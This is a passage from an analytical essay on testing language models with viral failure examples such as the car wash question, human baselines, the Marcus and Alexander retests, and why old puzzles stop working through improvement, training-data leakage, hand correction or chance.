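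Wunderlich also wrote that GPT-5 was about as reliable as the average human, but the two percentages measure different things. GPT-5 gave different answers to the same question in different runs, whereas each person presumably answered once. The human score of 71.5 per cent could mean that most people would get the question right every time and the rest would get it wrong every time, or that nearly everyone is sometimes careless. To find out which, Rapidata would have had to ask the same people again, which is hard to do fairly because they may remember the question.

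About 2,850 people chose "walk", and hardly anyone would conclude that they don't understand what a car wash is for. People who understand can therefore still get this question wrong, at least when they answer quickly on their phones, contrary to the critics' usual assumption. That assumption may still hold for people who are paying attention. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered correctly in none of its ten runs, which is much worse than the human result, so the human errors don't make the model's performance normal.

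### Whether the question is ambiguous

Many people objected that the question doesn't say where the car is. Someone who seriously asks whether to walk presumably thinks walking is possible, perhaps because the car is already at the car wash or somebody else is bringing it. On that reading, "walk" is sensible advice. In conversation, a person might ask what the speaker meant, but neither the models nor Rapidata's respondents had that option. Marina Danilevsky, another scientist at IBM, said that such challenges test whether a model can work out what the user intends, and that a model that always asked "What do you mean?" would drive people crazy.

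The question is ambiguous about where the car is, but this doesn't explain most of the models' wrong answers. If the models had assumed that the car was already at the car wash, some of them should have said so. According to Wunderlich, they cited the short distance, fuel and the environment instead. Claude Opus 4.5 came closest to the other reading when it suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it. Jo's experiment is better evidence because, in one condition, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told that the user was at home and the car was in the driveway. This removed most of the ambiguity, yet Claude still failed to recommend driving in 14 of 20 runs.

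The same objection applies to the people, because nobody collected their explanations. Some of those who chose "walk" may have imagined that the car was already at the car wash. Others may have seen the words "50 meters" and answered from the distance alone.

### People on Marcus's prompts

Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluation of language models, ran an earlier comparison with people after Marcus and Scott Alexander's exchange about GPT-3 in 2022. It had its workers complete five prompts that Marcus had used as evidence against GPT-3.

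One puzzle was the story in which GPT-3 had sent a lawyer to court in a bathing suit. Of 15 people, Surge counted 7 who put the lawyer in trousers, 6 who chose the bathing suit and 2 who avoided the issue. By a stricter count of the printed answers, 5 had the lawyer wear the bathing suit to court.

In three prompts, somebody says that they grew up in Mykonos, Hamburg or Trenton, and the text stops just before they name the language they speak fluently. Marcus thought the Trenton prompt should continue with "English", but GPT-3 wrote "Spanish". Surge printed five human answers for each town and reported that a third of all the answers named a language other than the obvious one. One answer for Mykonos was Dothraki, a language from *Game of Thrones*. In the last prompt, somebody leaves their keys in a pub, goes home, and says where the keys are "now". Marcus had marked GPT-3 wrong for putting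 them in a purse, but by Surge's count half of the ten printed human answers also put the keys somewhere other than the pub.

These results weaken Marcus's use of the prompts, because people who plainly understand courts, towns and keys gave answers he would have marked as failures. They were writing stories, and an odd detail makes a story more interesting. But in the human answers about the bathing suit, one writer hoped that the judge wouldn't hold the lawyer in contempt and another wanted to distract the jury from the evidence, so they evidently knew that the choice was outrageous. GPT-3's continuation, in which a bailiff escorts the lawyer into the courtroom, gives no sign of this either way.

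Surge's sample was small, and its choice of prompts favoured GPT-3 because it left out clearer mistakes, such as GPT-3's wrong total for the shelf of trophies, which were less likely to be jokes. A fair human baseline would use all of the critic's prompts, including those that people almost never get wrong.

### Careless people and trained people

People can miss an obvious problem in a question even when they know enough to notice it. In 1981 Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Many answered "two", although they knew that the Ark was Noah's. This is called the Moses illusion. The car wash question is similar in that most of its wording also fits a familiar question with a ready answer, but this doesn't show that people and models make the mistake for the same reason.

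How well people do also depends on what they are told beforehand. Andrew Lampinen examined an earlier comparison in which people had done better than language models at sentences with several nested clauses. The people had received instructions and a lot of practice, while the models had received only the test sentences. When Lampinen gave large models a short prompt, with much less content than the people's training, they did better than the people. He also reanalysed the human data and found that people may have been no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first. Those models are now several years old, but any comparison that prepares one side better than the other has the same problem.

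Rapidata's respondents had no preparation, whereas Li and colleagues gave their raters written instructions and training before asking them about everyday choices with an unstated condition, such as the need to bring the car. The raters chose the action that met the condition in 96.5 per cent of their ratings. This figure is somewhat too high as a human baseline, because Li and colleagues kept only the questions on which raters largely agreed, and their questions differed from Rapidata's. Still, GPT-5's seven out of ten is about level with Rapidata's app users and well below the trained raters, so the choice of baseline affects how the model's performance is judged.

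## How often old examples stop working

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander tested the newest version of GPT-3 at the time on 15 prompts that Marcus had published as failures by earlier models, and it answered most of them correctly. His retest started a public argument with Marcus and Davis about what it proves when an example stops working. Those models are long out of date, but retests on the models of 2026 run into the same problems.

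### Alexander's fifteen prompts

In *My Bet*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander described a cycle. Somebody releases an impressive model, and a critic, usually Marcus, shows that it fails at trivial tasks and argues that they need true intelligence. A year or two later, a larger model can do these tasks, and the critics find slightly harder ones.

Nine of the 15 prompts came from a January 2020 article in which Marcus listed failures of GPT-2, the model before GPT-3. In one, someone puts two trophies on a table and adds another. GPT-2 gave the total as five, and GPT-3 gave three. GPT-2 wrote that people who drink hydrochloric acid by the bottle will "get sick of it fast", while GPT-3 wrote that they will probably die. Alexander counted five to seven of GPT-3's nine answers as right, depending on how strictly they are marked. In one of the two clear failures, GPT-3's answer left a third of a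 litre in a broken bottle after all the water had come out.

The other six prompts were the ones Marcus and Davis had published in MIT Technology Review as failures of GPT-3. Alexander counted four as right. The person drinking cranberry and grape juice now took a sip to find out how it tasted, and the host with the wide table took its legs off. The lawyer still wore the bathing suit to court, but GPT-3 added that this would not normally be appropriate, and Alexander gave the answer half a mark. The one clear failure was a story in which Penny tells Janet not to buy Jack a top because he already has one, which GPT-3 continued with "He will like a bottom."

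Alexander asked each question in Marcus's exact wording and also asked a similar one, in case OpenAI had added the originals to the training data. He concluded that each of Marcus's examples "gets corrected within a year or two, in the next GPT model". His results don't support this for every example, because three of the 15 answers were still clearly wrong.

Alexander acknowledged that correcting a failed example does not prove a program is intelligent. If a user typed "Hello" in the middle of an hour-long conversation, the early chatbot ELIZA would start a new one. A programmer could fix that in a second version without giving ELIZA anything like human intelligence. Alexander therefore claimed only that the published examples were poor evidence for Marcus's view of language models, not that he had refuted it.

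### The whole list again

Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, reran their full list from 2020, which had 80 prompts after they removed repeats. Successes rose from 45 to 50 per cent, failures fell from 45 to 40 per cent, and flawed answers stayed at 10 per cent.

Some answers had become worse. In 2020 GPT-3 had correctly given seven as the number of frogs on a log that starts with six, after two leave and three join, but the 2022 version gave five. The older model's output had also called a photograph of Gustav Klimt with Andy Warhol a fake, but the newer one's dated it to no earlier than 1928, ten years after Klimt's death.

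Davis and Marcus objected that Alexander had been "tipping the scales" by testing only prompts that GPT-3 had failed, because such a test can detect improvement but not decline. Even an unchanged model will get some of its old failures right on a second try, through regression to the mean. Davis and Marcus expected some decline because companies release a new model if it does better on average on the measures they care about, and nobody aims to make sure that it can still solve every question an old model solved.

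The two retests don't conflict. A model that succeeds on half of such prompts has a 34 per cent chance of getting at least four of any six right. Answers also varied between runs on prompts used in both retests. Alexander got a clearly correct answer to the grape juice prompt, but Davis and Marcus got the answer that the drink was "not going to taste great", which they marked as flawed.

The rise from 45 to 50 per cent probably understates the improvement. The 2020 figure combines two settings. GPT-3 succeeded in 59 per cent of the tests at temperature 0 but only 31 per cent at temperature 0.7, and Davis and Marcus ran the 2022 version only at 0.7. At that temperature, the success rate rose by 19 points, which is more than chance would easily produce. The comparison is still rough because the 2020 runs also used a penalty for repeated words. The 2022 marking was also strict. In a test about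 a diner without a spoon, GPT-3's answer was marked as a failure because it suggested asking the waiter for a spoon but then mentioned a fork.

Even so, the 2022 version at temperature 0.7 did worse than the 2020 version at temperature 0. Anyone who compares two versions at different settings can therefore find progress or decline where there is none. Davis and Marcus did find that the newer model was much less likely to give bizarre answers or wander off the subject. That matters especially for hand-picked failures, because people publish the most absurd answers.

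### The bet that Alexander declined

Marcus agreed that the probability of a correct answer to any given example had gone up, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but he denied that the general problems had gone away. He offered Alexander a bet about GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He predicted that if GPT-4 had basically the same design with more data, and OpenAI gave him and Davis unrestricted access, they would find "lots of examples of failures" within a day, in physical, temporal and causal reasoning, among other things.

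In a second post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander declined because he also expected them to find many. He had predicted only that particular failures would disappear in later versions, and he didn't think Marcus disputed this. The two men therefore expected much the same from GPT-4, but they disagreed about whether the improvement would continue until models reasoned as well as people. Alexander pointed out that Marcus accepted each version solved more problems than the last, yet could not name a kind of problem that no later version would solve.

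Alexander also asked a five-year-old the same questions. She scored 73 per cent and GPT-3 scored 63. Marcus had argued that GPT-3's mistakes showed it had no model of the world, so Alexander asked whether the girl lacked one too. One child's answers can't establish much about children in general, but they show that it is possible to have understanding and still score low on these prompts.

The bet would have been a poor test even if Alexander had accepted it. Marcus did not say how many failures count as "lots" or limit the number of attempts. Two people who ask 1,000 questions in a day can expect about ten failures from a model that errs 1 per cent of the time. A bet on the share of wrong answers to questions written in advance would have tested GPT-4 better.

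Alexander gave a 97 per cent chance that, before 2030, someone would release a language model that Marcus would admit was significantly better than those of 2022. He expected the existing examples to stop working quickly, but he gave only a 66 per cent chance that by 2030 a model would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, for example by doing better than a ten-year-old.

After GPT-4 came out in March 2023, one of Alexander's readers gave it the same 15 prompts and reported that it got all of them right. The reader first told GPT-4 to complete the prompts in 50 words or fewer, which Alexander had not done, and did not try the rest of Marcus's prompts. This retest had the same weakness as Alexander's, since it used only prompts that at least one earlier model had failed. But a perfect score on such prompts is hard to attribute to chance, particularly since two versions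 had failed three of them. Marcus soon pointed to new mistakes, in which GPT-4 could not correctly say which word or letter came third. These were real failures, though not of the physical, temporal or causal kinds that he had named in his bet.

### A bet with fixed terms

In June 2022, Alexander made a bet with one of his readers about programs that draw pictures from a description. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 often included the right objects but got the relationships between them wrong. Surge AI listed five prompts in the bet, including an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick and a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, a program could draw at least three of the five correctly, with ten attempts at each.

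Alexander (2025), in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, described repeated tests of image models for a bet. He claimed to have won with Google's Imagen in September 2022, but an independent evaluation found its pictures not good enough. DALL-E 3 and Midjourney also failed in January 2024, when Surge AI accepted nine of ten pictures of a cat in a top hat, but most of the basketballs that should have been red looked orange. ChatGPT 4o met the terms of the bet in 2025.

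In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus granted that Alexander had strong grounds to say he had won, but disputed that five successful prompts showed a mastery of compositionality, the ability to build wholes out of their parts. The rules support his caution because they allowed ten attempts at each prompt and required only one to be correct. A program that draws a prompt correctly one time in five has an 89 per cent chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts.

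This was still a better retest than the earlier ones, because both sides had agreed on the prompts and the pass mark before the later programs existed. It also tested how quickly examples stop working. Alexander had expected such problems to go away after "a few months of future research", but they took almost three years.

### Old failures in new papers

Researchers have also retested larger sets of examples. In 2017 Jia and Liang published an automatic method for altering the passages in a reading test called SQuAD so that they misled language systems but not people. Bowman compared the results with those of later models. The scores run up to 100 and measure how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one.

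| Model | Original passages | First altered set | Second altered set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet (2017) | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT (2018) | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet (2019) | 89 | 69 | 77 |

Within two years, the distance from a perfect score had fallen by about half on both altered sets. The alterations still lowered XLNet's score by 20 points on the first set and 12 on the second, compared with 42 and 31 for ReasoNet. The weakness Jia and Liang had found was smaller but had not disappeared. Someone who retested a few passages that ReasoNet got wrong would have seen the improvement but not the remaining weakness.

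Bowman complained that other researchers kept citing the 2017 result as if it described newer models. A prize-winning 2020 paper used it to support a claim about "current deep learning systems", although the systems Jia and Liang tested predated the training methods then in use. He found similar statements in other widely cited papers.

Bowman drew a random sample of ten papers that analysed language models at a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT. The median gap between a model's release and the paper about it was nearly three years, and at another conference later that year it was two years. Ten papers are a small sample, and Bowman accepted that there can be good reasons for the delay. Careful analysis takes time, and researchers often choose an older model to reproduce earlier findings.

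The delay still misleads people who read the literature as a whole, because they compare the newest models' successes with older models' weaknesses. BERT did slightly worse than chance on one version of the Winograd schema test, in which a model has to work out what a pronoun refers to, while the later DeBERTa scored 96 per cent. Bowman noted that researchers could usually have run their BERT tests on DeBERTa without changing them.

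### The car wash question on later models

Successors to the models that failed the car wash question in February 2026 soon came out. Christopher Horrocks asked chatbots a version of the question in March, April and May, and published the results in *The Carwash Test, Part II*. In his version, the car is dirty and the car wash is 100 feet away. His method, set out in *The Carwash Test*, was to open a new chat each time, ask once and count the first answer.

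DeepSeek's R1 went from wrong to right. In April its visible reasoning reached the correct answer, then treated the question as a riddle and ended with "walk". In May, after DeepSeek had updated the model, it again mentioned a riddle but kept the correct answer. The French company Mistral's assistant went the other way. In March its model gave the right answer in two of three modes, and the newer model that replaced it, Mistral Medium 3.5, did so in none. (In one of the three modes the newer model asked four clarifying questions, which Horrocks counted as a failure.)

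These changes are based on single answers. A model that gets the question right half the time has a one in four chance of being wrong in April and right in May, even without an update. This is a realistic possibility, because Wunderlich had found 15 models that were right in some runs and wrong in others.

GPT-5.4's failure is better established. It recommended walking in March and again in May, both with and without extended reasoning. It also failed a similar question at a very high reasoning setting in the *GPT vs Opus frontier model reasoning benchmark report* (2026). In the same report, GPT-5.5 got the question right at all three of its settings, and so did Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

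GPT-5.5 still made the mistake in some tests. With reasoning switched off, Horrocks got the same wrong answer, word for word, from GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5. With reasoning on, all but 5.4 were right. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 also answered in favour of walking in one of Opper's later sessions. A critic could present the question as either solved or unsolved on the same model, depending on the settings and wording.

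An unchanged model can seem to improve when it is tested differently. GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, was right in one of Wunderlich's ten runs. Li and colleagues instead compared the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" as its final answer. The model favoured "drive" in all six wordings, giving it about 11 times the probability of "walk" on average. Without the model's name, a reader might mistake these two results for progress between versions.

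Horrocks's totals do not suggest that the question was becoming easier for chatbots in general during those months. Before May, 13 of his 38 answers were wrong. In May, 21 of 51 were wrong, but seven of those came from three companies he had not tested before. Excluding those companies, 34 per cent of answers were wrong in both periods. The comparison is rough because the mix of models and modes changed between the periods.

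All of these retests took place before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. By late November, GPT-6.2 Astra was out. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, describes it as excellent at extremely hard problems and bad at working out what users want. The car wash question requires that kind of judgement, but his criticism is a general impression from use and can't replace testing the model on the question.

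### The retests side by side

The table lists the retests that name both their questions and their models. It includes *Humanity's Last Exam*, whose organisers kept questions that leading 2024 models failed.

| Questions | How people chose them | Old model | New model | Right on the new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 prompts by Marcus | GPT-2 failed them all | GPT-2 | GPT-3 (2022) | 5, plus 2 debatable |
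| 6 prompts by Marcus and Davis | GPT-3 failed them all | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-3 (2022) | 4, plus 1 debatable |
| The same 15 prompts | Old failures | GPT-2 and GPT-3 | GPT-4 | 15 |
| 80 prompts by Marcus and Davis | Full list, including successes | GPT-3 (2020), 45% | GPT-3 (2022) | 50% |
| Altered SQuAD passages | Altered to mislead models | ReasoNet, scores of 39 and 50 | XLNet | Scores of 69 and 77 |
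| 5 image prompts | Fixed in a bet | DALL-E 2, fewer than 3 | ChatGPT 4o | At least 3 |
| *Humanity's Last Exam* | Several models failed them | GPT-4o and others, 3–8% | Claude Fable 5 | 55.5%, without picture questions |
| Car wash, reasoning on | Viral failure | DeepSeek R1 (April 2026), wrong | DeepSeek R1 (May 2026) | 1 of 1 |
| Car wash, three modes | Viral failure | Mistral 3, 2 of 3 | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 0 of 3 |
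| Car wash, reasoning at medium or above | Viral failure | GPT-5.4, wrong | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 3 |
| Car wash, reasoning off | Viral failure | GPT-5.2, wrong | GPT-5.5 | 0 of 1 |

Nearly every row shows improvement, but in most of them the old model had failed all or almost all of the questions, so there was little or no room for decline. The newer model did slightly better on the 80 prompts, much better on the SQuAD passages and worse in the Mistral comparison, the only cases that left much room for it to do worse. The rows also differ too much to average. The car wash rows use at most three answers from each model, while *Humanity's Last Exam* has more than 2,000 questions.

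The large sets provide the best evidence that old failures tend to disappear, because chance can't account for gains of 25 points or more over so many questions. How long a single puzzle keeps working varies widely. DeepSeek's wrong answer was gone within a week, GPT-5.4's was still there after more than a month, and the image prompts lasted almost three years. The only way to know whether an old example still works on a particular model is to try it.

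### New failures

People kept finding new failures as old examples stopped working. The car wash question appeared three years after GPT-4 solved Marcus's 15 prompts. The Poke's *This hilarious video of ChatGPT's struggle to spell 'Seventeen'* (September 2026) presented another failure, in which ChatGPT counted aloud, "E, that's three. E, that's still three." The article did not identify the model.

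*This is DEFINITELY worth $2 trillion*, by the writer Alex Berenson, describes another recent case. His daughter uploaded a ninth-grade geometry problem to Claude. Three angles in the problem had the same position and size, but Claude mistook the third for the wider angle next to it. It therefore got 105 degrees instead of 75, and gave y as 21 instead of 15. It repeated the mistake when she corrected it, and conceded only when she made it consider exactly where the angle was. Berenson accepted that the best models can solve very hard mathematics, but concluded that the consumer versions are still far from fully reliable. One conversation is better evidence for that conclusion than for a claim about understanding.

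Larger collections show more clearly that a model can solve one example and still make similar mistakes. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in all ten of Wunderlich's runs of the car wash question, but it avoided the trap in only 44.5 per cent of the 1,145 impossible tasks that Wu and colleagues published in July 2026. GPT-5.5, which could solve the car wash question with reasoning on, avoided it in 45.5 per cent. The tasks test a related weakness, though the scores are low partly because Wu and colleagues searched for questions that a model would fail.

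Newer models from the same company usually did better on that set, but not always. Claude Opus 4.7 scored ten points more than Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.5 scored four points more than GPT-5.4. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 14.4 per cent, while the older DeepSeek-R1 scored 23.8. These figures are more informative than a retest of old failures because every model answered the same questions, and the older models could have scored higher than the newer ones.

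*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 544 easy prompts collected at Google, selected partly because a failure by a leading model would be surprising. One prompt is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The best five of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the prompts correctly on a single try. Across all the models, 73 per cent of the wrong answers involved visual perception, as did Claude's mistake about the angle. By then, mistakes on easy questions were most common with pictures, whereas Marcus's examples had all been text.

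### Whether failures are getting harder to find

A critic can keep finding examples indefinitely even if each one takes far more work to find. Marcus allowed for this in 2022, when he wrote that GPT-4 might produce fewer "absolute howlers per attempt" and that breaking it might take three paragraphs instead of one. The car wash question is 18 words long, so longer prompts have not proved necessary. But its length doesn't show how many other questions people had tried on the same chatbots without getting a funny answer.

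The results from *Humanity's First Exam* suggest that a critic trying prompts without a strategy would now need many of them to find a failure. If a model fails 2 to 4 per cent of such prompts independently, the critic needs about 75 to 150 for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. Text-only prompts would probably require more attempts, since most of the mistakes involved pictures. Marcus and Davis's list produced failures in almost half the tests in 2020, but they had filtered the questions beforehand, so the two figures can't show how much the effort has grown.

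Critics who know a model's weak points need far fewer attempts to find a failure, and software can now do much of the searching. Wu and colleagues started with impossible tasks written by experts and used a model to produce more. Another model tried to answer each one. If it identified the task as impossible, a third model rewrote the task to hide the problem better, and the process was repeated. Such a search may take many attempts but little of a person's time, so attempts and hours of human work have to be counted separately.

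Nie and colleagues made such a count for the models of 2018 and 2019, recording how many of their writers' attempts succeeded in each round. A comparable test today would give equally skilled people the same time and rules with several successive models, and would report every attempt. If each model failed on a smaller share of attempts than the one before, Alexander could cite the results as steady improvement. Marcus could still cite the remaining failures, but he would have to say how many attempts it took to find them.

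## Why old examples stop working

At least four reasons may explain why a newer model solves a puzzle that an older one failed. Each leads to a different prediction about how the newer model will do on unpublished questions of the same kind.

A newer model that solves an old puzzle may have become better at such questions in general, in which case it should also solve most fresh variants. The puzzle and its answer may have entered the training data, since critics who publish a failure usually publish the right answer with it. The model could then reproduce the answer without doing any better on variants. The developer may have corrected the mistake by hand, for example by training the model on a good answer or adding an instruction to the system prompt. Or the old model may have failed because of bad luck in sampling, and would often pass if asked again.

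| Explanation | Old model, original puzzle | New model, original puzzle | New model, close copies | New model, fresh variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General improvement | Mostly wrong | Mostly right | Mostly right | Mostly right |
| Answer in the training data | Mostly wrong | Mostly right | Right only if nearly identical | No better than before |
| Correction by hand | Mostly wrong | Mostly right | Mostly right | Right only if the correction covers the whole type |
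| Chance | Often right | Often right | Often right | No better than before |

### Gary Smith and the forty contractors

In January 2022 Gary Smith published some of GPT-3's answers to everyday questions. He had asked it four times whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with your eyes closed. Two answers were yes, one was no, and one was "That depends. Do you have a TV?" He also asked why the number of times Trump tweets "great" is correlated with the temperature in Pyongyang three days later, and got eight silly answers.

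In Mind Matters' *The AI Illusion*, Smith reported that when he asked again on 18 March, GPT-3 advised against the stairs both times. Every time he asked about Pyongyang, it said there was no known reason for the correlation. Smith had read that OpenAI used about 40 contractors to label data, and he concluded that GPT-3 had trained on the questions or, more likely, that "the human labelers hand-coded good answers".

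Smith then tried new questions. On 18 March GPT-3 answered that a box is easier to catch than an angry cat because boxes are larger, and that there was no definitive answer to whether a campfire should be started with a match or a bat. The next day it answered that a box is easier to catch because it is stationary, and it chose the match. Smith thought the contractors had corrected the answers overnight. He then asked whether a box or a match is better for starting a fire, and took GPT-3's still evasive answer as confirmation that they had.

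The statistician Andrew Gelman published Smith's suspicion on his blog, and another writer at Mind Matters (2022) wondered whether a person was feeding GPT-3 its answers. Katyanna Quach, a reporter at The Register, asked OpenAI, and a spokesperson replied that the company "does not hire copywriters to edit generated answers". Smith then wrote that he had been mistaken, though he was still puzzled. He had got the same evasive answer repeatedly one day and the same sensible answer repeatedly the next, so chance didn't seem to explain the change.

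A reader of the blog found a likely explanation by running Smith's questions on two versions of GPT-3. The answers from 18 March resembled those of text-davinci-001, and the answers from 19 March those of the newer text-davinci-002. Smith had probably used a different model each day without noticing. This would also explain why GPT-3 improved overnight on questions he had only just thought of. The contractors would have had to find those questions, write answers and get them into the model within a day. When Smith asked whether to use random numbers to grade students, GPT-3 answered no on 19 March but gave an evasive answer again on 28 March. If a contractor had written the 19 March answer, it would probably not have disappeared so soon.

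### What the contractors did

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the contractors' work. OpenAI's researchers used it to turn GPT-3 into a set of models called InstructGPT, in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 further on them. This step used about 13,000 training prompts.
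2. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' answers to the same prompt. The researchers used rankings for about 33,000 prompts to train a second model, which predicted how highly the contractors would rate an answer.
3. The researchers adjusted GPT-3 by reinforcement learning so that it produced answers to which the second model gave high scores.

The contractors therefore influenced how later versions answered, rather than editing replies before users saw them. But it was reasonable to ask whether Smith's questions had reached them. Most of the prompts came from customers who had typed them into the Playground, OpenAI's website for trying its models. OpenAI repeatedly showed people who used InstructGPT models there a notice that it could train on their data. According to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, text-davinci-002 also learned from answers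 written by people and from model-generated answers that had received high scores.

The spokesperson denied only that people edited generated answers, so published failures may still have been among the training prompts. Nobody showed that a contractor had written an answer to any question from Smith, or from Marcus and Davis, though outsiders couldn't rule it out without seeing OpenAI's training data. The suspicion persisted, and a comment under a later article by Marcus claimed, "They often patch stuff that I post publicly", but gave no evidence.

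There is better evidence that the contractors' work improved answers to questions outside the training data. Ouyang and colleagues tested the models on prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answer to GPT-3's in 85 per cent of comparisons. The researchers also used TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness that includes questions selected because GPT-3 got them wrong. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. Without the selected questions, the gain was only a couple of percentage points smaller, so regression to the mean can explain little of it.

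### Corrections by instruction

Companies sometimes correct a known weakness by hand. O'Reilly quotes an instruction in a Claude system prompt to number each letter, word or character before answering a counting question. Willison suggests reading a system prompt as a list of things the model used to do before its developer told it not to. Breunig thinks Anthropic almost certainly replaced the counting instruction in Claude 4 by training the model to count step by step.

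An instruction like this should help as much with a made-up word as with a famous one. The model would then pass fresh variants too, so anyone who tested only letter counting could mistake the correction for a broader improvement in spelling. Other spelling questions, such as which letter comes third in a word, would help tell the two apart. So would testing the same model through the API, where Anthropic does not apply the app's system prompt updates.

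### Letter counting after "strawberry"

In 2024 people liked to ask chatbots how many r's there are in "strawberry". The answer is three, but the chatbots often answered two. *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) reports that most models of that generation miscounted letters about half the time. The usual explanation is that models receive tokens instead of letters. GPT-4's software, for example, splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", and splits "STRAWBERRY" differently. The model has to learn from its training text how each piece is spelled.

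Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, reported that by November 2025 the most advanced models could correctly say how many r's are in "strawberry" when asked directly, but that slight variations could still cause errors. Gemini, for instance, failed when they misspelled the word with an extra r and added a parenthesis. They wrote that such examples were not hard to find and that they had selected them from a few attempts, but they gave no count. A month later, Dataconomy's *GPT-5.2 still counts two Rs in strawberry* (2025) reported that the newer OpenAI model still answered two, while six other assistants answered three.

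On 28 April 2026, ChatGPT's official X account announced that the chatbot could "at long last" say how many r's are in "strawberry". Users promptly asked about "cranberry", which also has three r's, and one user was told it had a single r. TechRadar (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 counted three r's in "strawberry" but two in "cranberry". 9to5Google's *ChatGPT finally knows how many 'R's are in 'strawberry'* reported that ChatGPT repeatedly found only one r in "cranberry".

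Both outlets suggested that OpenAI might have hard-coded the answer for "strawberry", but their only evidence was that ChatGPT got "strawberry" right and "cranberry" wrong. That difference counts against a general correction to letter counting. It fits a correction for one word, but it also fits ChatGPT having learned the answer from its training data, since people had been discussing "strawberry" online for nearly two years. A model that counts letters with moderate success will also get some words right and others wrong without any correction. If ChatGPT had simply reused its answer for "strawberry", it would have been right about "cranberry", which also has three r's.

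An experiment by Rabe and colleagues shows how an ordinary improvement can produce a similar contrast. They trained two small models on the same text in the same order, but gave one of them extra information about how each token is spelled. When they asked about "strawberry", the ordinary model answered two and the other answered three. A leaked answer can't explain this difference because both models had seen the same text, and nobody had corrected the answer by hand. Yet the better speller was right on only 27.4 per cent of 2,450 other letter-counting questions, compared with 12.6 per cent for the ordinary model. Someone who tried "strawberry" and then a few other words might well have suspected hard-coding. (Rabe and colleagues report only one answer to the "strawberry" question from each model, so chance may have played a part.)

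A model can also get "strawberry" right without counting. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) tested small, older open models, including Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2. They did little better than the 33 per cent expected from guessing, and the Qwen and Gemma models answered "1" to most questions. A model with the same habit of answering "3" would get both "strawberry" and "cranberry" right.

### Published answers in the training data

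*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 30 riddles from the internet and 30 altered versions. The models ran without extended reasoning. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which is just the next day, so the riddle no longer has a trick.

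To test how well the models had memorised the original riddles, Fascendini and colleagues gave them the first 40 per cent of each one and asked for the rest. The models reproduced up to 43 per cent of the riddles almost word for word. Models that reproduced more riddles also tended to answer more of the originals correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 means identical rankings. The correlation alone is weak evidence that memorised answers helped, because a better model might be better at both memorising and solving riddles.

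A comparison between riddles is more convincing. Greater memorisation of a riddle was associated with 1.43 times the odds of a right answer on the original, but 0.76 times the odds on the altered version. If memorisation were only a sign of general ability, results should have been better on both. A leaked puzzle can therefore make a model worse at variants whose right answer is different. But the study used old riddles rather than failures that critics had recently published, so it doesn't show how often critics' examples stop working because of leakage.

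A chatbot with web search can look up a puzzle while answering, even if the puzzle wasn't in its training data. When TechRadar asked Grok the car wash question, Grok replied that the car had to come too and that the question had become "a popular test". Grok may have got this from its training data or from a search, and TechRadar did not report which. Repeating the question with search switched off would help to identify the source.

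### A test that would separate the explanations

A single retest of an old puzzle can't separate the four explanations, but researchers could do so by preparing before the next model comes out:

1. Keep access to the old version. This is easiest with models whose files anyone can download, because companies withdraw old models from their apps.
2. Before the new version's release, write at least 20 variants of the puzzle with several different right answers, and do not publish them. Include some close copies and some questions that need the same ability but look different.
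3. Ask both versions the original and every variant many times, with the same settings and without web search.
4. Report all the answers, including those to variants that the old version got right.

The last step matters because keeping only the variants that the old version failed would bring back regression to the mean. The number of variants also matters more than the number of runs. Running 20 variants 20 times each shows much more about the type of puzzle than running one variant 400 times, which only measures how a model does on that variant.

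The variants also need careful design. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), which looked for information about letters inside 16 models, reports a problem with its first set of counting questions. Long words tended to have high counts, and about half of the questions whose answer was three asked about the letter e, so many answers could be predicted without counting. After the researchers balanced the questions, guessing from a word's length, its repeated letters or the letter in question worked no better than always giving the most common answer.

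Suppose, using invented numbers, that the old version solves both the original puzzle and the unpublished variants in 10 per cent of runs, while the new version solves the original in 95 per cent and the variants in 60 per cent. The old version's low score rules out chance as the main explanation. The 50-point gain on the variants comes from either general improvement or a correction that covers the whole type of question. The original gained 85 points, so the other 35 probably come from something specific to the published puzzle, such as leakage or a narrow correction. If both had gained 85 points, there would be no sign that the published puzzle had received special treatment.

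Separating leakage from a narrow correction is harder. If a critic first published the puzzle after the new version's training data ended, the published answer can't have leaked into that data. If the advantage disappears when researchers use the API instead of the app, the system prompt or something else in the app is probably responsible. But a developer may also have trained the model on the puzzle deliberately, and researchers can't distinguish that from accidental leakage without the developer's training records.

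## Altered puzzles with controls

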